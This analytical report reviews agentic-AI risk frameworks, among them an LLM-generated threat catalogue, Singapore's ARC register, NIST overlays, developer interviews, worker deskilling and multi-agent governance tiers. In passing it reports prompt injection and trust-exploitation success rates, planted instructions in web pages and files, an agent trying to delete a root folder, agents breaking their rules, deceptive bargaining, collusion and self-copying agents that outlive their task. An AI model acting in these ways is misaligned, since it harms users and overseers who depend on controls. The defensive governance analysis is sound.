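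Monitoring can also create risks. According to the catalogue, performance records can reveal which components a whole group of agents depends on, which would help an attacker choose a target. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) lists threats that OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems does not cover, including active security monitoring that distorts the agents' context.

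The set-cover method assumes that the list of risks stays the same while an organisation chooses its controls. If a control adds new risks, the organisation has to update the list after each choice and check whether the remaining controls address them. For approval, addressing the new risks might mean limiting the number of requests per reviewer and showing the full chain of actions.

Frameworks can receive credit here through circular reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the Government Accountability Office's call for human supervision gives auditors grounds to demand approval procedures that resist fatigue. But an agency could meet a general requirement for supervision by sending every action to one overworked reviewer. ATFAA-SHIELD more specifically calls for spreading approval among several independent validators.

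### Biases in the catalogue

The way the team generated its threats probably lowers the scores. The team prompted the language model to leave out risks that NIST publications and related work already covered, then scored NIST's framework and others against the threats that remained. The exclusion was incomplete, since the paper credits a NIST document with directly covering several threats, including poisoned knowledge bases. Even so, the 193 threats are ones the team considered new, so a framework that covers few of them may still cover many other agent risks.

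Generous scoring has the opposite effect, because general duties count as moderate coverage. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the true figure could be above or below 65.3%.

A model-generated catalogue also reflects the text given to the model. The 86 chapters include a whole part on NVIDIA's software for building agents and discuss planning methods in detail. A different text would probably have produced other threats. The model can also make an invented threat sound well documented. One entry describes a hypothetical company whose regional support agents learned different values from different groups of people. It gives customer satisfaction as 7.8 out of 10 for conversations with one group of agents and 6.2 for conversations across several. The entry introduces this as a "scenario", but a reader could easily mistake the figures for measurements.

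Some threats have much better evidence than others. The paper cites an experiment in which direct prompt injection succeeded in 41.2% of cases, while attacks that exploited one agent's trust in another succeeded in 82.4%. The coverage figure counts a threat backed by this kind of evidence the same as an imagined one. Nguyen and colleagues say in a disclaimer that the items are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed weaknesses in any product.

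Giving every item equal weight has a large effect because the categories differ so much in size. Data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation have 34 items each, together 53% of the catalogue. Injection has only seven, so perfect guidance on injection would add less than four percentage points to a framework's score, even though the catalogue places dozens of specific threats under that category and its neighbours. Weighting by expected loss would be better in principle, but nobody has estimated losses for the 193 items.

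Nguyen and colleagues belong to Crew Scaler, an organisation with a pending application for US charitable status, and they were answering a request for views on security problems. Respondents to such a request have more reason to point out gaps than to report that existing guidance works. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report widespread agreement among respondents that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant to agents but need adapting. Nguyen and colleagues take a less moderate view, writing that the security assumptions behind most existing frameworks do not hold for multi-agent systems.

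The comparison is still useful to a company that can study only one or two frameworks. It gives the company a reason to begin with OWASP, which ranks first under every scoring rule in the table. The category averages also show that OWASP's advice is stronger on memory and identity than on data leakage.

### The Eticas mapping

Galdon Clavell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared the categories of the Eticas taxonomy with 18 outside frameworks, including laws, technical standards and academic lists. For each pair they recorded a close match, a weaker match or no match.

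The agentic AI category has a close match in five of the 18 frameworks, a weaker match in two (the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework), and no match in the other 11. The bias and fairness category has a close match in 12. The low count for agentic AI is more convincing because the rule is lenient: a single matching subcategory is enough for the whole category to count as a close match.

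Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, because laws and standards take years to negotiate, while agents became common products in about 18 months. They write that only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agentic AI directly. Their table doesn't quite support this, because it also shows a close match with AIR 2024, a list of risks that researchers extracted from regulations and company policies in 2024.

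Three assessments of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework differ. Nguyen and colleagues find that it covers 48.7% of the threats, Galdon Clavell and colleagues find that it matches agentic risks weakly, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that it contains no references to agents. These findings can all be correct, because the framework's general duties to identify and manage risks apply to agents without naming them. Nguyen and colleagues also appear to have scored the framework together with a separate NIST document on attacks against machine learning, which supplies most of the specific measures.

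The difference is partly due to policy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues prefer "named gaps over weak matches" because an auditor who sees a gap will look for another framework, while a weak match may fail when someone relies on it. They applied this policy when comparing their own taxonomy with the 12 risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI. Seven areas had direct coverage, four had partial coverage, and intellectual property had none. They published all three groups, which lets readers choose whether to count the partial matches (92% coverage) or leave them out (58%).

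Their mapping has weaknesses too. Eticas staff judged the matches by hand, and the company sells AI audits, so it benefits if clients believe existing frameworks are inadequate for agents. The paper discloses this interest and describes the mappings as tentative.

Even a close match between a threat and a framework is little evidence of safety, because it doesn't measure how often a model fails. Seven of the outside frameworks address leaks of personal data. In published test results that Galdon Clavell and colleagues used as an example, a 2023 version of GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in none of the trials when given no examples, in 51% after one example of a disclosure, and in 84% after three. A table of matches would look the same at any of these rates. The model is old, and most of the seven frameworks appeared after it, so the test does not show that the frameworks failed.

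## Controls chosen by what an agent can do in Singapore's government register

An organisation with many agents can keep one long list of risks and apply only the relevant part to each agent. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, takes this approach in its Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) give two reasons for it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*: assessing every agent from scratch is unsustainable in the long run, and developers can't tell from general principles what to build.

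The framework, ARC, has some official standing. Its developers worked with Singapore's digital ministry and cybersecurity agency, according to the project's home page, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that the national guidance on agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

### From the parts of an agent to 46 risks

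ARC divides an agent into 20 elements. Four are components: the language model, tools, instructions and memory. Three concern design: how agents connect to one another, what roles and permissions they have, and how people monitor them. The other 13 are capabilities, meaning actions the agent can take on its own, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments.

Khoo and colleagues organised their controls by capability rather than by tool because there are too many tools, and they change so fast that separate controls for each would soon be out of date. Several competing products let an agent search the web, and they all create much the same risks, but a single connection to GitHub lets an agent both read code and change it.

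Each risk in the register combines an element with a failure mode and a hazard. There are three failure modes: the agent performs badly, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The nine hazards range from data breaches to the spread of false information. For example, an attacker could manipulate an agent (failure mode) by planting instructions on a website that the agent reads through its internet access (element), and so cause almost any of the hazards.

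Twenty elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 combinations. Many make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. Their register lists 46 risks. Eighteen come from components and design and apply to every agent. Each of the other 28 belongs to a capability.

The evidence rule keeps out imagined threats, but it also keeps out new kinds of failure until they occur or a researcher demonstrates them. The register covers only safety and security, so it has no entry for staff losing the skill to check an agent's work. One hazard's description mentions biased decisions, but none of the 46 risks describes an agent making one.

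### Three levels of control

The register recommends controls for each risk and gives every control one of three levels:

- Cardinal controls are fundamental, and developers must adopt them as written.
- Standard controls allow developers to adopt the measure or adapt it in a meaningful way.
- Best practice controls are recommendations for high-risk systems.

An earlier version of the framework had two lists of controls for the general risks. According to GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework*, an organisation could enforce the shorter list for all its agents and keep the longer one for critical systems. The framework now uses levels to make this distinction for individual controls.

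The three levels shorten the list less than one might expect, because 47 of the 88 controls are cardinal, 29 are standard and 12 are best practice. Some of the rankings are also hard to understand. Storing the results of repeated database queries, which mainly saves computing power, is cardinal. Denying agents access to personal data they don't need is only best practice, although it directly applies the principle of least privilege. Khoo and colleagues say the levels reflect how critical a control is, but they don't explain individual rankings.

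### 88 controls or 108

GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* gives totals of 46 risks and 88 controls. A copy by the AI company LatticeFlow, titled *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* and dated December 2025, gives 46 risks and 108 controls.

The counts of 88 and 108 controls describe the same register. The controls in LatticeFlow's copy are numbered only up to 88. The total of 108 comes from adding up the controls listed under each risk, so human approval of high-impact actions, for example, is counted five times because it appears under five risks. The current figure is therefore 88. Two of these controls, one on system health alerts and one on limits to simultaneous queries, nearly repeat two others, which leaves about 86 different measures.

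The figure of 108 is still useful as the number of links between risks and controls. It works out to an average of 1.2 risks per ARC control, compared with 4.1 scenarios per control in the Unified Control Framework, so ARC does very little consolidation. Its controls are narrow and fairly concrete, which saves a company much of the work of configuring them. The list gets shorter only when the company leaves out risks that don't apply.

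The register links some risks to the wrong controls. In most of its second half, the controls appear one or two places away from the risks they fit. For example, the only control listed for reproducing copyrighted material is a notice that an AI system wrote the text. The register also lists good documentation of software interfaces as a control for the exposure of sensitive data while an agent operates a computer. These mismatches appear in both the paper's appendix and LatticeFlow's copy. A careful reader can find the right controls nearby, but software that imported the table would give developers the wrong instructions.

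### Two agents in the register

Two invented agents show how the selection works. The document agent answers employees' questions from the company's files, which it can read but not change. The analyst agent also reads those files, but it plans its own work, chooses its tools, writes and runs code, and emails the results to customers without anyone checking them first.

The register lists no risks under natural-language communication. It lists six risks about harmful or false content under multimodal generation, which covers images, audio and video. Khoo and colleagues apply those six to a text-only agent in their example, and the table does the same.

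| Element | Example of a risk | Example of a control | Document agent | Analyst agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Someone tampers with a tool | Test new tools in a sandbox | 11 risks | 11 risks |
| Design | The agent has excessive permissions | Give each agent its own identity | 7 | 7 |
| Natural-language communication | The agent invents a fact | Let users check answers against sources | 6 | 6 |
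| File and data management | A file contains hidden instructions | Scan outside files first | 4 | 4 |
| Planning | A plan overlooks safety | Run stress tests before release | 0 | 2 |
| Tool use | The agent picks the wrong tool | Confirm irreversible actions with a person | 0 | 1 |
| Code execution | The agent runs vulnerable code | Isolate the code and block network access | 0 | 2 |
| Official communication | An email makes a false promise | Use approved templates | 0 | 2 |
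| **Total** | | | **28** | **35** |

Matching each capability control to the risk it describes, and counting each control once, gives the following lists:

| Level | Document agent | Analyst agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 26 | 37 |
| Standard | 18 | 23 |
| Best practice | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **53** | **70** |

With the links as printed, the document agent still has 53 controls and the analyst agent has 72.

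The analyst agent could send confidential figures to the wrong customer or run destructive code, but its list of controls is only about a third longer than the document agent's. Both agents get 35 controls from the 18 general risks. The document agent can do very little harm, yet it starts with more controls than the Unified Control Framework has in total.

Some of the document agent's 28 risks can't occur. Three involve errors, attacks or feedback loops between agents, but this agent works alone. Another is accidental file deletion, which the register assigns to any agent that handles files, even one that can't change them.

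The analyst agent, by contrast, may have capabilities that nobody declared, because it can run code, and code can download web pages, call other software and change system settings. Isolating the code and blocking its network access prevents the agent from using those capabilities. If the company relaxes the isolation, the capabilities for internet access, programmatic interfaces and system management would add five risks, bringing the total to 40.

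### How the relevance threshold shortens the list

A company then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each. Only risks that reach both minimums require controls. A cautious company sets lower minimums, so more risks require controls.

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate this with a hypothetical research agent that plans a search, reads the web and writes a report. They write that 38 risks apply and that ten of those are relevant, and they cite risks 53 and 54, although the register has only 46. These figures probably come from a longer, earlier version. The detailed assessment in the appendix has 28 entries, and nine of them meet the minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Those nine have 17 controls, the same number as in the main text.

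Most of the reduction comes from the threshold, which removes 19 of the 28 entries and leaves a list that one team could manage.

The threshold also leaves only three of the 18 general risks relevant for the research agent, even though the paper presents the general risks as the source of minimum standards for all agents. The paper doesn't say whether a cardinal control is still compulsory when its risk falls below the threshold.

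Some risks are left off the agent's list because a control is already in place. The assessment rates the use of a compromised language model as very unlikely because the agent uses models from trusted providers. It rates malicious input in the system instructions as unlikely because special markers separate the instructions from the user's text. Both measures are cardinal controls in the register. Once the risks are marked "not relevant", the agent's list has no requirement to keep those measures, so someone could later switch to an unvetted model without violating it. Rating each risk as if it had no controls would avoid this but make the list longer.

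Setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood can also exclude severe but less likely risks. Under the research agent's thresholds, a risk with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 needs controls, but one with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 does not. If the company multiplied the two ratings, the second risk would score higher, at 15 against 12.

### What remains after the controls

Under ARC, organisations must assess risk again once the controls are in place. Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk even then, and they tell organisations to add technical or other measures if the risk is too high. They say residual risk commonly comes from weak controls, such as a filter trained on past attacks that misses a new one, or from combinations of capabilities.

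Combinations of capabilities matter a great deal for the analyst agent, because an attacker could use its file access and email together to steal data. The register has entries for exposed data and for false statements in emails, but none for this combination. The agent's six capabilities form 15 pairs, so listing every pair would soon recreate the kind of catalogue that ARC was meant to avoid. The framework leaves these risks to the final assessment, where catching them depends on whether the assessors think of the dangerous pair.

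This process takes staff time because developers fill in forms on their agent's capabilities, risks and controls, and a central team checks them. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* estimates that adapting the framework to an organisation takes six to twelve months. GovTech has also written software for the assessments, described in *ARCvisor* (2025). The software leaves decisions to people so that someone remains accountable.

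Khoo and colleagues say they have not yet tested ARC's risks and controls empirically, so nobody knows whether agents that went through the process cause fewer incidents.

### NIST's overlays for one agent or several

NIST is planning another way to select from a long list. Its catalogue SP 800-53 contains security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems, and NIST publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections from it. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular situation. It can add controls, fill in values the catalogue leaves open, or explain what a control means for a certain technology.

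NIST's project web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), proposes five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

Both agent overlays were still proposals when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026. The most recent document was a January outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the agent overlays last and expected to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. It also planned full drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026, but neither appears on the October page.

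According to the outline, NIST starts from its own list of attacks on AI systems and finds the SP 800-53 controls that counter them. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to the use case. For least privilege, the draft adds an explanation that the minimum access rights should cover models and data pipelines as well as people. The sample table doesn't change the requirement itself for any of its 11 controls, and for ten of them it changes only the explanation.

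This makes adoption easier for an organisation that already uses SP 800-53, since its auditors know the controls and have evidence for many of them. But the list is still long. The incomplete draft for predictive AI names 59 controls and enhancements (additions that make a control stricter). NIST also assumes the organisation has already implemented the baseline for moderate-impact systems, so a company without it would have much more to do.

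The overlays would also distinguish less between agents than ARC does. The document agent and the analyst agent would start from the same overlay because both are single agents, even though only one can run code or write to customers. Each organisation would have to account for that difference itself when it adapted the controls. The overlays are voluntary. They deal with security, so they would mostly not cover an agent that gives bad advice without being attacked.

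### What 35 developers did in practice

ARC and the overlays both depend on developers working through a list. *The Perils of Agency* offers some evidence of how developers deal with risks when they build agents. The researchers interviewed 35 developers from different IBM product teams for about an hour each. All had worked on the risks of an agent for users.

Before the interview, each developer chose three principles of special concern, such as privacy or reliability, and rated how relevant the associated risks were to the product. During the interview, they ranked five of the relevant risks, then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls act on the causes, and protective controls on the consequences.

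Nineteen of the 35 worried about inaccuracy, the most common concern, because a small error can grow over a series of actions. Ten worried about damage to the systems an agent is connected to. One IT agent alarmed its company's security team by trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains all the system's other folders. Eight worried that an agent would break the rules they had given it, which were often just written instructions.

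The controls the developers described fall into a few familiar types: human oversight, limits on actions, access control, validation and data cleaning. However, each developer drew a diagram for only one risk, so the study can't show how many controls a whole product had or whether the same ones would have addressed its other risks.

Developers also prioritised risks, much as ARC's threshold requires, but they did so according to what would hurt the product. They focused on risks to the agent's performance, its adoption by users or a client's needs, and gave less attention to privacy and job losses. If such developers rated impact and likelihood on their own, harms to other people would probably be the ones to fall below the threshold, so ARC's central team has good reason to check the ratings.

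The researchers compared the developers' concerns with IBM's AI Risk Atlas and identified ten agentic risks. The atlas did not fully cover three of them: broken agent policies, compounding errors and compounding delays. ARC's register has entries close to the first two, on models that ignore constraints and on errors that spread between agents. It has nothing on delays, which are mainly a problem of product quality.

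The study's main finding is that developers often reduced risk by making the product less of an agent. They limited its autonomy or ability to adapt, gave it simpler goals, or restricted the systems it could reach. They also lacked reliable ways to tell whether a control worked, so their preference for removing the risky behaviour is understandable.

The interviewees all came from one company and had already worked on these risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. The three researchers who coded the interviews worked at IBM at the time, although they discussed the themes with colleagues outside IBM.

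ARC gives developers the same incentive. Its definition of official communication covers only messages that an agent publishes without human oversight. If a person approves every email, the analyst agent no longer has that capability, and two risks and four controls drop off its list. Removing code execution takes away two more risks and seven more controls. The list would then have 31 risks and 59 controls, but the agent could no longer send emails without approval or analyse data with code.

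That tradeoff is sensible for many tasks, since a company should not pay for capabilities it doesn't need. But a tired or hurried reviewer can still approve emails that contain false promises, and the register would no longer list that risk.

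## 8,356 risk scenarios for workplace agents and the harms to workers

A person who has to approve every email an agent writes spends the day checking emails instead of writing them. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues studied what agents do to the people who work with them in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026). They had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for workplace tasks, added 233 real cases, and sorted them all into 15 categories with 44 subcategories. The second-largest category is capability erosion, the gradual loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee an agent.

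### Three layers of risk

La Malfa and colleagues used 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in hundreds of jobs. The tasks come from 209 jobs in 20 industries. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote up to five scenarios for each task and labelled each scenario with a severity and a mode of deployment. The mode is either automation, where the agent does the task without the worker, or augmentation, where the agent helps the worker do it.

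The prompt told the model to look for risks at three layers:

- Capability covers the agents, their goals and the environment they act in. A diagnostic agent that aims to process as many cases as possible may put off the difficult ones.
- Human interaction covers how people work with agents and with one another. Clinical staff may feel pressure to follow an automated triage score against their own judgement.
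- Systemic impact covers consequences beyond the task. If a whole profession uses agents that favour established solutions, its knowledge may become less varied.

The human interaction layer accounts for 91% of the capability erosion scenarios and the capability layer for only 2%, so a register built from an agent's parts and abilities, like GovTech's, can easily miss these scenarios.

### When a scenario gets a new category

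La Malfa and colleagues started from the 12-category taxonomy in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. GPT-4o-mini matched each generated scenario to the closest entry, and the researchers matched the real cases by hand. They then looked for recurring themes among the scenarios that did not fit any entry. They added a theme as a new subcategory if it belonged under an existing category, and as a new category otherwise.

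This rule keeps the list short but favours the old headings. The main text sets no threshold for when a poor match counts as no match, and the small model made that decision for 97% of the material.

The real cases consist of 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study in which researchers attacked live agents. One category, geopolitical and security risks, came only from the incidents and includes none of the 8,356 generated scenarios. A model that works through job tasks one at a time can therefore miss a type of harm that has already happened.

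The categories also mix events with impacts. If an agent gives bad advice and the company loses money, the case fits both "erroneous actions" and "financial losses". However, workers in the study liked having the consequences named.

### What the validation measured

Forty-five workers from ten jobs each rated ten scenarios about their own job. On average, they rated the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for fit with the task. The paper's count of 450 scenarios includes repeats, because workers in the same job rated the same ten. The sample contains 100 different scenarios, about 1% of the 8,356.

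Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all 8,356 scenarios and gave an average of 4.81 for plausibility. When GPT-4o also rated 370 of them, the two models agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a scenario was plausible, neutral or implausible. This is weak evidence of reliability, because two models that rate nearly everything as plausible will nearly always agree.

In a usability test, 26 workers each classified five scenarios using three taxonomies. They found the new taxonomy easier than the older generative AI one in 54 comparisons, harder in 30, and equally easy in 46. The reported 64% preference excludes the ties. With ties included, workers found the new taxonomy easier in 42% of the 130 comparisons. Average ease-of-use ratings were close, at 5.75 and 5.46 out of 7. La Malfa and colleagues left the MIT risk taxonomy out of these comparisons because workers had put 52% of the scenarios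 in one catch-all category.

None of this measures how often the risks occur. A worker who rates a scenario as plausible agrees only that it could happen. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the shares describe only their collection of scenarios and may reflect the choice of tasks, prompt and model.

### Agents that replace and agents that assist

The table shows eight of the categories, with the severity ratings that GPT-4o-mini assigned.

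| Category | Share of scenarios | Agent assists a worker | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 69% | 88% |
| Capability erosion | 21.3% | 97% | 21% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 17% | 60% |
| Defective outputs | 8.0% | 57% | 35% |
| Reputational risks | 6.2% | 28% | 55% |
| Financial losses | 5.8% | 9% | 70% |
| Psychological and social risks | 4.1% | 88% | 25% |
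| Employment displacement | 1.0% | 1% | 93% |

Most erroneous actions involve an agent that misreads a situation or recommends the wrong thing. In 69% of them, the agent is assisting a worker who acts on the mistake, so having a person involved doesn't prevent the harm. That share is only moderately higher than the share for all scenarios, about 57% of which involve assisting agents. Capability erosion stands out much more, with assisting agents in 97% of its scenarios.

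La Malfa and colleagues conclude that automation concentrates risk in the organisation and augmentation concentrates it in the worker. For capability erosion, this follows partly from the definitions, because a worker can rely too heavily on an agent only while still doing the task. Full automation removes all the practice, so skills could fade even faster. The table is therefore not evidence for managers that automating a task protects the skill behind it.

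The severity ratings could also lead organisations to overlook capability erosion. The model rated 79% of capability erosion scenarios as "limited", and an organisation that sets a minimum impact score, as GovTech's framework allows, might drop all of those scenarios. Each scenario describes one worker and one task, but a reviewer who has lost the skill to spot errors is a weaker safeguard in every later case.

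The category also combines two problems. About 80% of its scenarios concern judgement and oversight, including workers who stop questioning what the agent produces. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish reviewers who defer to a tool but could still find an error if something made them look from reviewers whose competence has deteriorated so far that they could not find it.

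### Evidence that skills fade

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy. In a study of several medical centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: only 19 doctors took part, the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and two other measures of performance did not fall significantly.

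Other evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of studies in which people performed better with generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access to it. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of their job without AI, although others had used it to learn new skills. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

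Skill loss under automation is therefore a reasonable thing to plan for, but nobody knows how fast it happens to people who supervise agents.

### Harms without an incident

Incident databases are unlikely to record a gradual loss of skill. The two databases used in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires it to be "sudden". The OECD's incident monitor has a broader definition that includes a "series of events", as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes. But its entries are built from news articles, so a gradual loss of skill would appear only if a journalist reported it.

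The same gap affects other slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that its sources probably undercount dependence on AI and subtle persuasion. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore poor evidence that capability erosion is rare. Generated scenarios can identify the harm, though they cannot show how common it is.

Researchers and developers also pay it little attention. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them on deskilling. They searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some work. Their explanation is plausible: companies focus on harms that regulators already cover and that a test can identify in a piece of text, and academics tend to follow the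 companies.

### What the usual controls do

Most control families act on the agent, while capability erosion happens to the person.

| Control family | Effect on capability erosion |
|---|---|
| Access limits | Little, because the worker can rely just as heavily on the agent within its permitted tasks |
| Logging | Can show that approvals are getting faster, but not whether the reviewer could have caught an error |
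| Adversarial testing | None if testers examine only the agent |
| Stop mechanisms | None, and someone with the skill must take over the work after a stop |
| Human approval | Depends on the skill, and may replace the work that kept it up |

Access limits can indirectly help workers keep their skills if an organisation uses them to reserve some tasks for people, but that would be a staffing decision. Loss of skill is also not among the hazards behind the ten principles in the Singapore Consensus.

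Human approval is the most vulnerable of the five controls. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because approving an agent's work gives people fewer chances to gather evidence and reason through a problem themselves. Rest relieves reviewer fatigue but does not restore lost skill.

Better automated checks can make this worse. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for both an automated checker and staff practice. While the checker works, more skilled staff would catch few extra errors, so the organisation cuts back on practice, even if its managers foresee the loss of skill. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These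 numbers are based on assumptions rather than workplace data, but they illustrate how one control can gradually weaken its backup.

A risk-to-control mapping would not record this. In the invented example of eight risks and five controls, human approval was the only control for biased decisions. If staff lose the ability to judge the agent's work, the table still has a "yes" for human approval against that risk. Leaving loss of skill off the list therefore makes other entries less reliable.

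### Measures that would help, and their owners

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says the remedy for lost skill is to restore the practice that AI displaced, which it calls straightforward in principle. Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways to restore practice and check whether it works, and they divide the duties between developers and deployers. The table adds one possible owner within each company.

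| Measure | What happens | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Staff regularly do the task without the agent | Deployer: head of the business unit |
| Rotation | Staff alternate between assisted and unassisted work | Deployer: manager who sets the schedule |
| Decision first | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's | Developer: product team |
| Planted errors | Testers insert known mistakes and count how many reviewers catch | Deployer: internal audit |
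| Role separation | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the work | Deployer: senior management |

Planted errors are especially useful because other signals are ambiguous. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that Singapore's updated governance framework for agents recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If overrides become rarer, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped looking. A planted error helps distinguish the two. If a reviewer misses it, a test without the agent shows whether they still have the skill. Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to judge people's performance.

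Some industries already require a minimum amount of practice. In the US, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Most office jobs have no licence to attach such a condition to.

Retraining people after a failure comes too late to protect the decisions they make before the retraining takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, training takes four periods to take effect, and staff lose 10% of their skill in each period. To stay at the required level until then, the organisation must start with 1.372 times the skill it needs, because three losses of 10% reduce 1.372 to 1.

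### Employment policy or agent control

A company could reply that all this belongs to employment policy. Skills depend on hiring, training and schedules, which a security team doesn't control. Labour law and collective agreements can also give workers a say in an employer's plans to time their approvals and plant errors in their work. A control list that covered every effect on workers would lose the advantage of being short. The OECD working paper *Using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* offers some support for this view, since it recommends enforcing existing law and filling the remaining gaps with workplace measures and collective agreements.

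The reply is persuasive about job losses and pay, which no permission setting can fix, but much weaker about workers' ability to check an agent's work. A company that lists human approval as a control is claiming that its reviewers can recognise a bad action. Whoever owns that control should have to show that this is true, just as they would have to show that an off switch works.

Employment policy may not cover this anyway. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found frameworks for protecting workers in relation to AI in only 39 countries, or 29%. Policies on AI skills are more common, but teaching people to use an agent doesn't preserve their ability to work without one. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but Gan and Gan note that it doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

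Employers also have limited reason to pay for workers' skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites the standard economic result that a competitive firm won't finance fully portable skills, because a trained worker can take them to another employer. Keeping people involved in a task the AI already does better also reduces output today.

The January 2026 version of the governance framework from IMDA, the Singapore authority, covers both technical controls and workers' skills. IMDA put least privilege, testing and monitoring under technical controls. In a separate passage on "tradecraft", it told organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and give staff enough training and work exposure to keep them. However, that passage is under the heading "end-user responsibility", so a company that assigns responsibility by heading could leave the problem to workers.

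If nobody is responsible for it, the security team can leave skills to the personnel department, which can offer a course on using the agent and do nothing more. No incident report will prompt either of them to reconsider. The company may discover the loss of skills only when the agent is unavailable, or when a reviewer approves a serious error that an experienced colleague would have caught. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat approvals as evidence of success when they train the next version. Careless approvals would then train the agent to produce work that is easy to approve.

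Even a named owner is not enough without measurement. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots practise manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient and had limited ability to determine how often they flew by hand.

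## Agents that cross organisational boundaries

An employer can retrain its own reviewers and switch off its own agents, but it has no such power over a supplier's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute examined this loss of reach for the Australian government in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. They sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

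- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules for a shared environment, such as an online marketplace. Each governs only its own agents.
- In open environments, no party sets the rules. Agents deal with strangers on the internet, and any common standards are voluntary.

An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are. It can also change tier without noticing. For example, a customer-service system designed for people leaves the first tier when a customer uses an AI agent to make an enquiry.

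| Tier | Risk factors | Failures they enable | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Agents exchange free text, share a base model, and check only their own part of the task | Misread requests, cascading errors, false consensus, data leaks | Fixed message formats, a final check against the original task, varied models, permission checks at each step |
| Federated | Organisations have different interests, use words differently, cannot inspect one another's agents and cannot reverse a deal alone | Unauthorised deals, deceptive bargaining, price collusion, exhausted shared resources | Agreed vocabulary, shared identities and logs, joint tests, cooling-off periods, automatic trading halts |
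| Open | Nobody vouches for strangers, and agents can alter the tools and ratings that others rely on | Fake identities, poisoned tools, agents that copy themselves and outlive their task | Distrust by default, exposure limits, narrow tasks, voluntary identity standards |

### Why risks and controls accumulate

Reid and colleagues describe ten risk factors for the first tier, nine more for the second and six more for the third, so a company in an open environment faces all 25. They call the lists selective and leave the choice of controls to each organisation.

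The earlier risks remain because a company that joins a marketplace still has its internal agents. Some also become harder to manage. Inside a company, managers can find out which agents run on the same model and replace some of them. In a marketplace, suppliers probably use the same few AI providers, but a buyer can be sure only if the rules require disclosure. On the open internet, nobody can verify which providers the agents use.

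Controls accumulate because each new one mainly addresses the new failures. A marketplace's dispute process, for example, does not stop a purchasing agent from misreading its own company's request. Shared controls also depend on local ones, as when a shared log combines the records each participant keeps.

### One purchase in three settings

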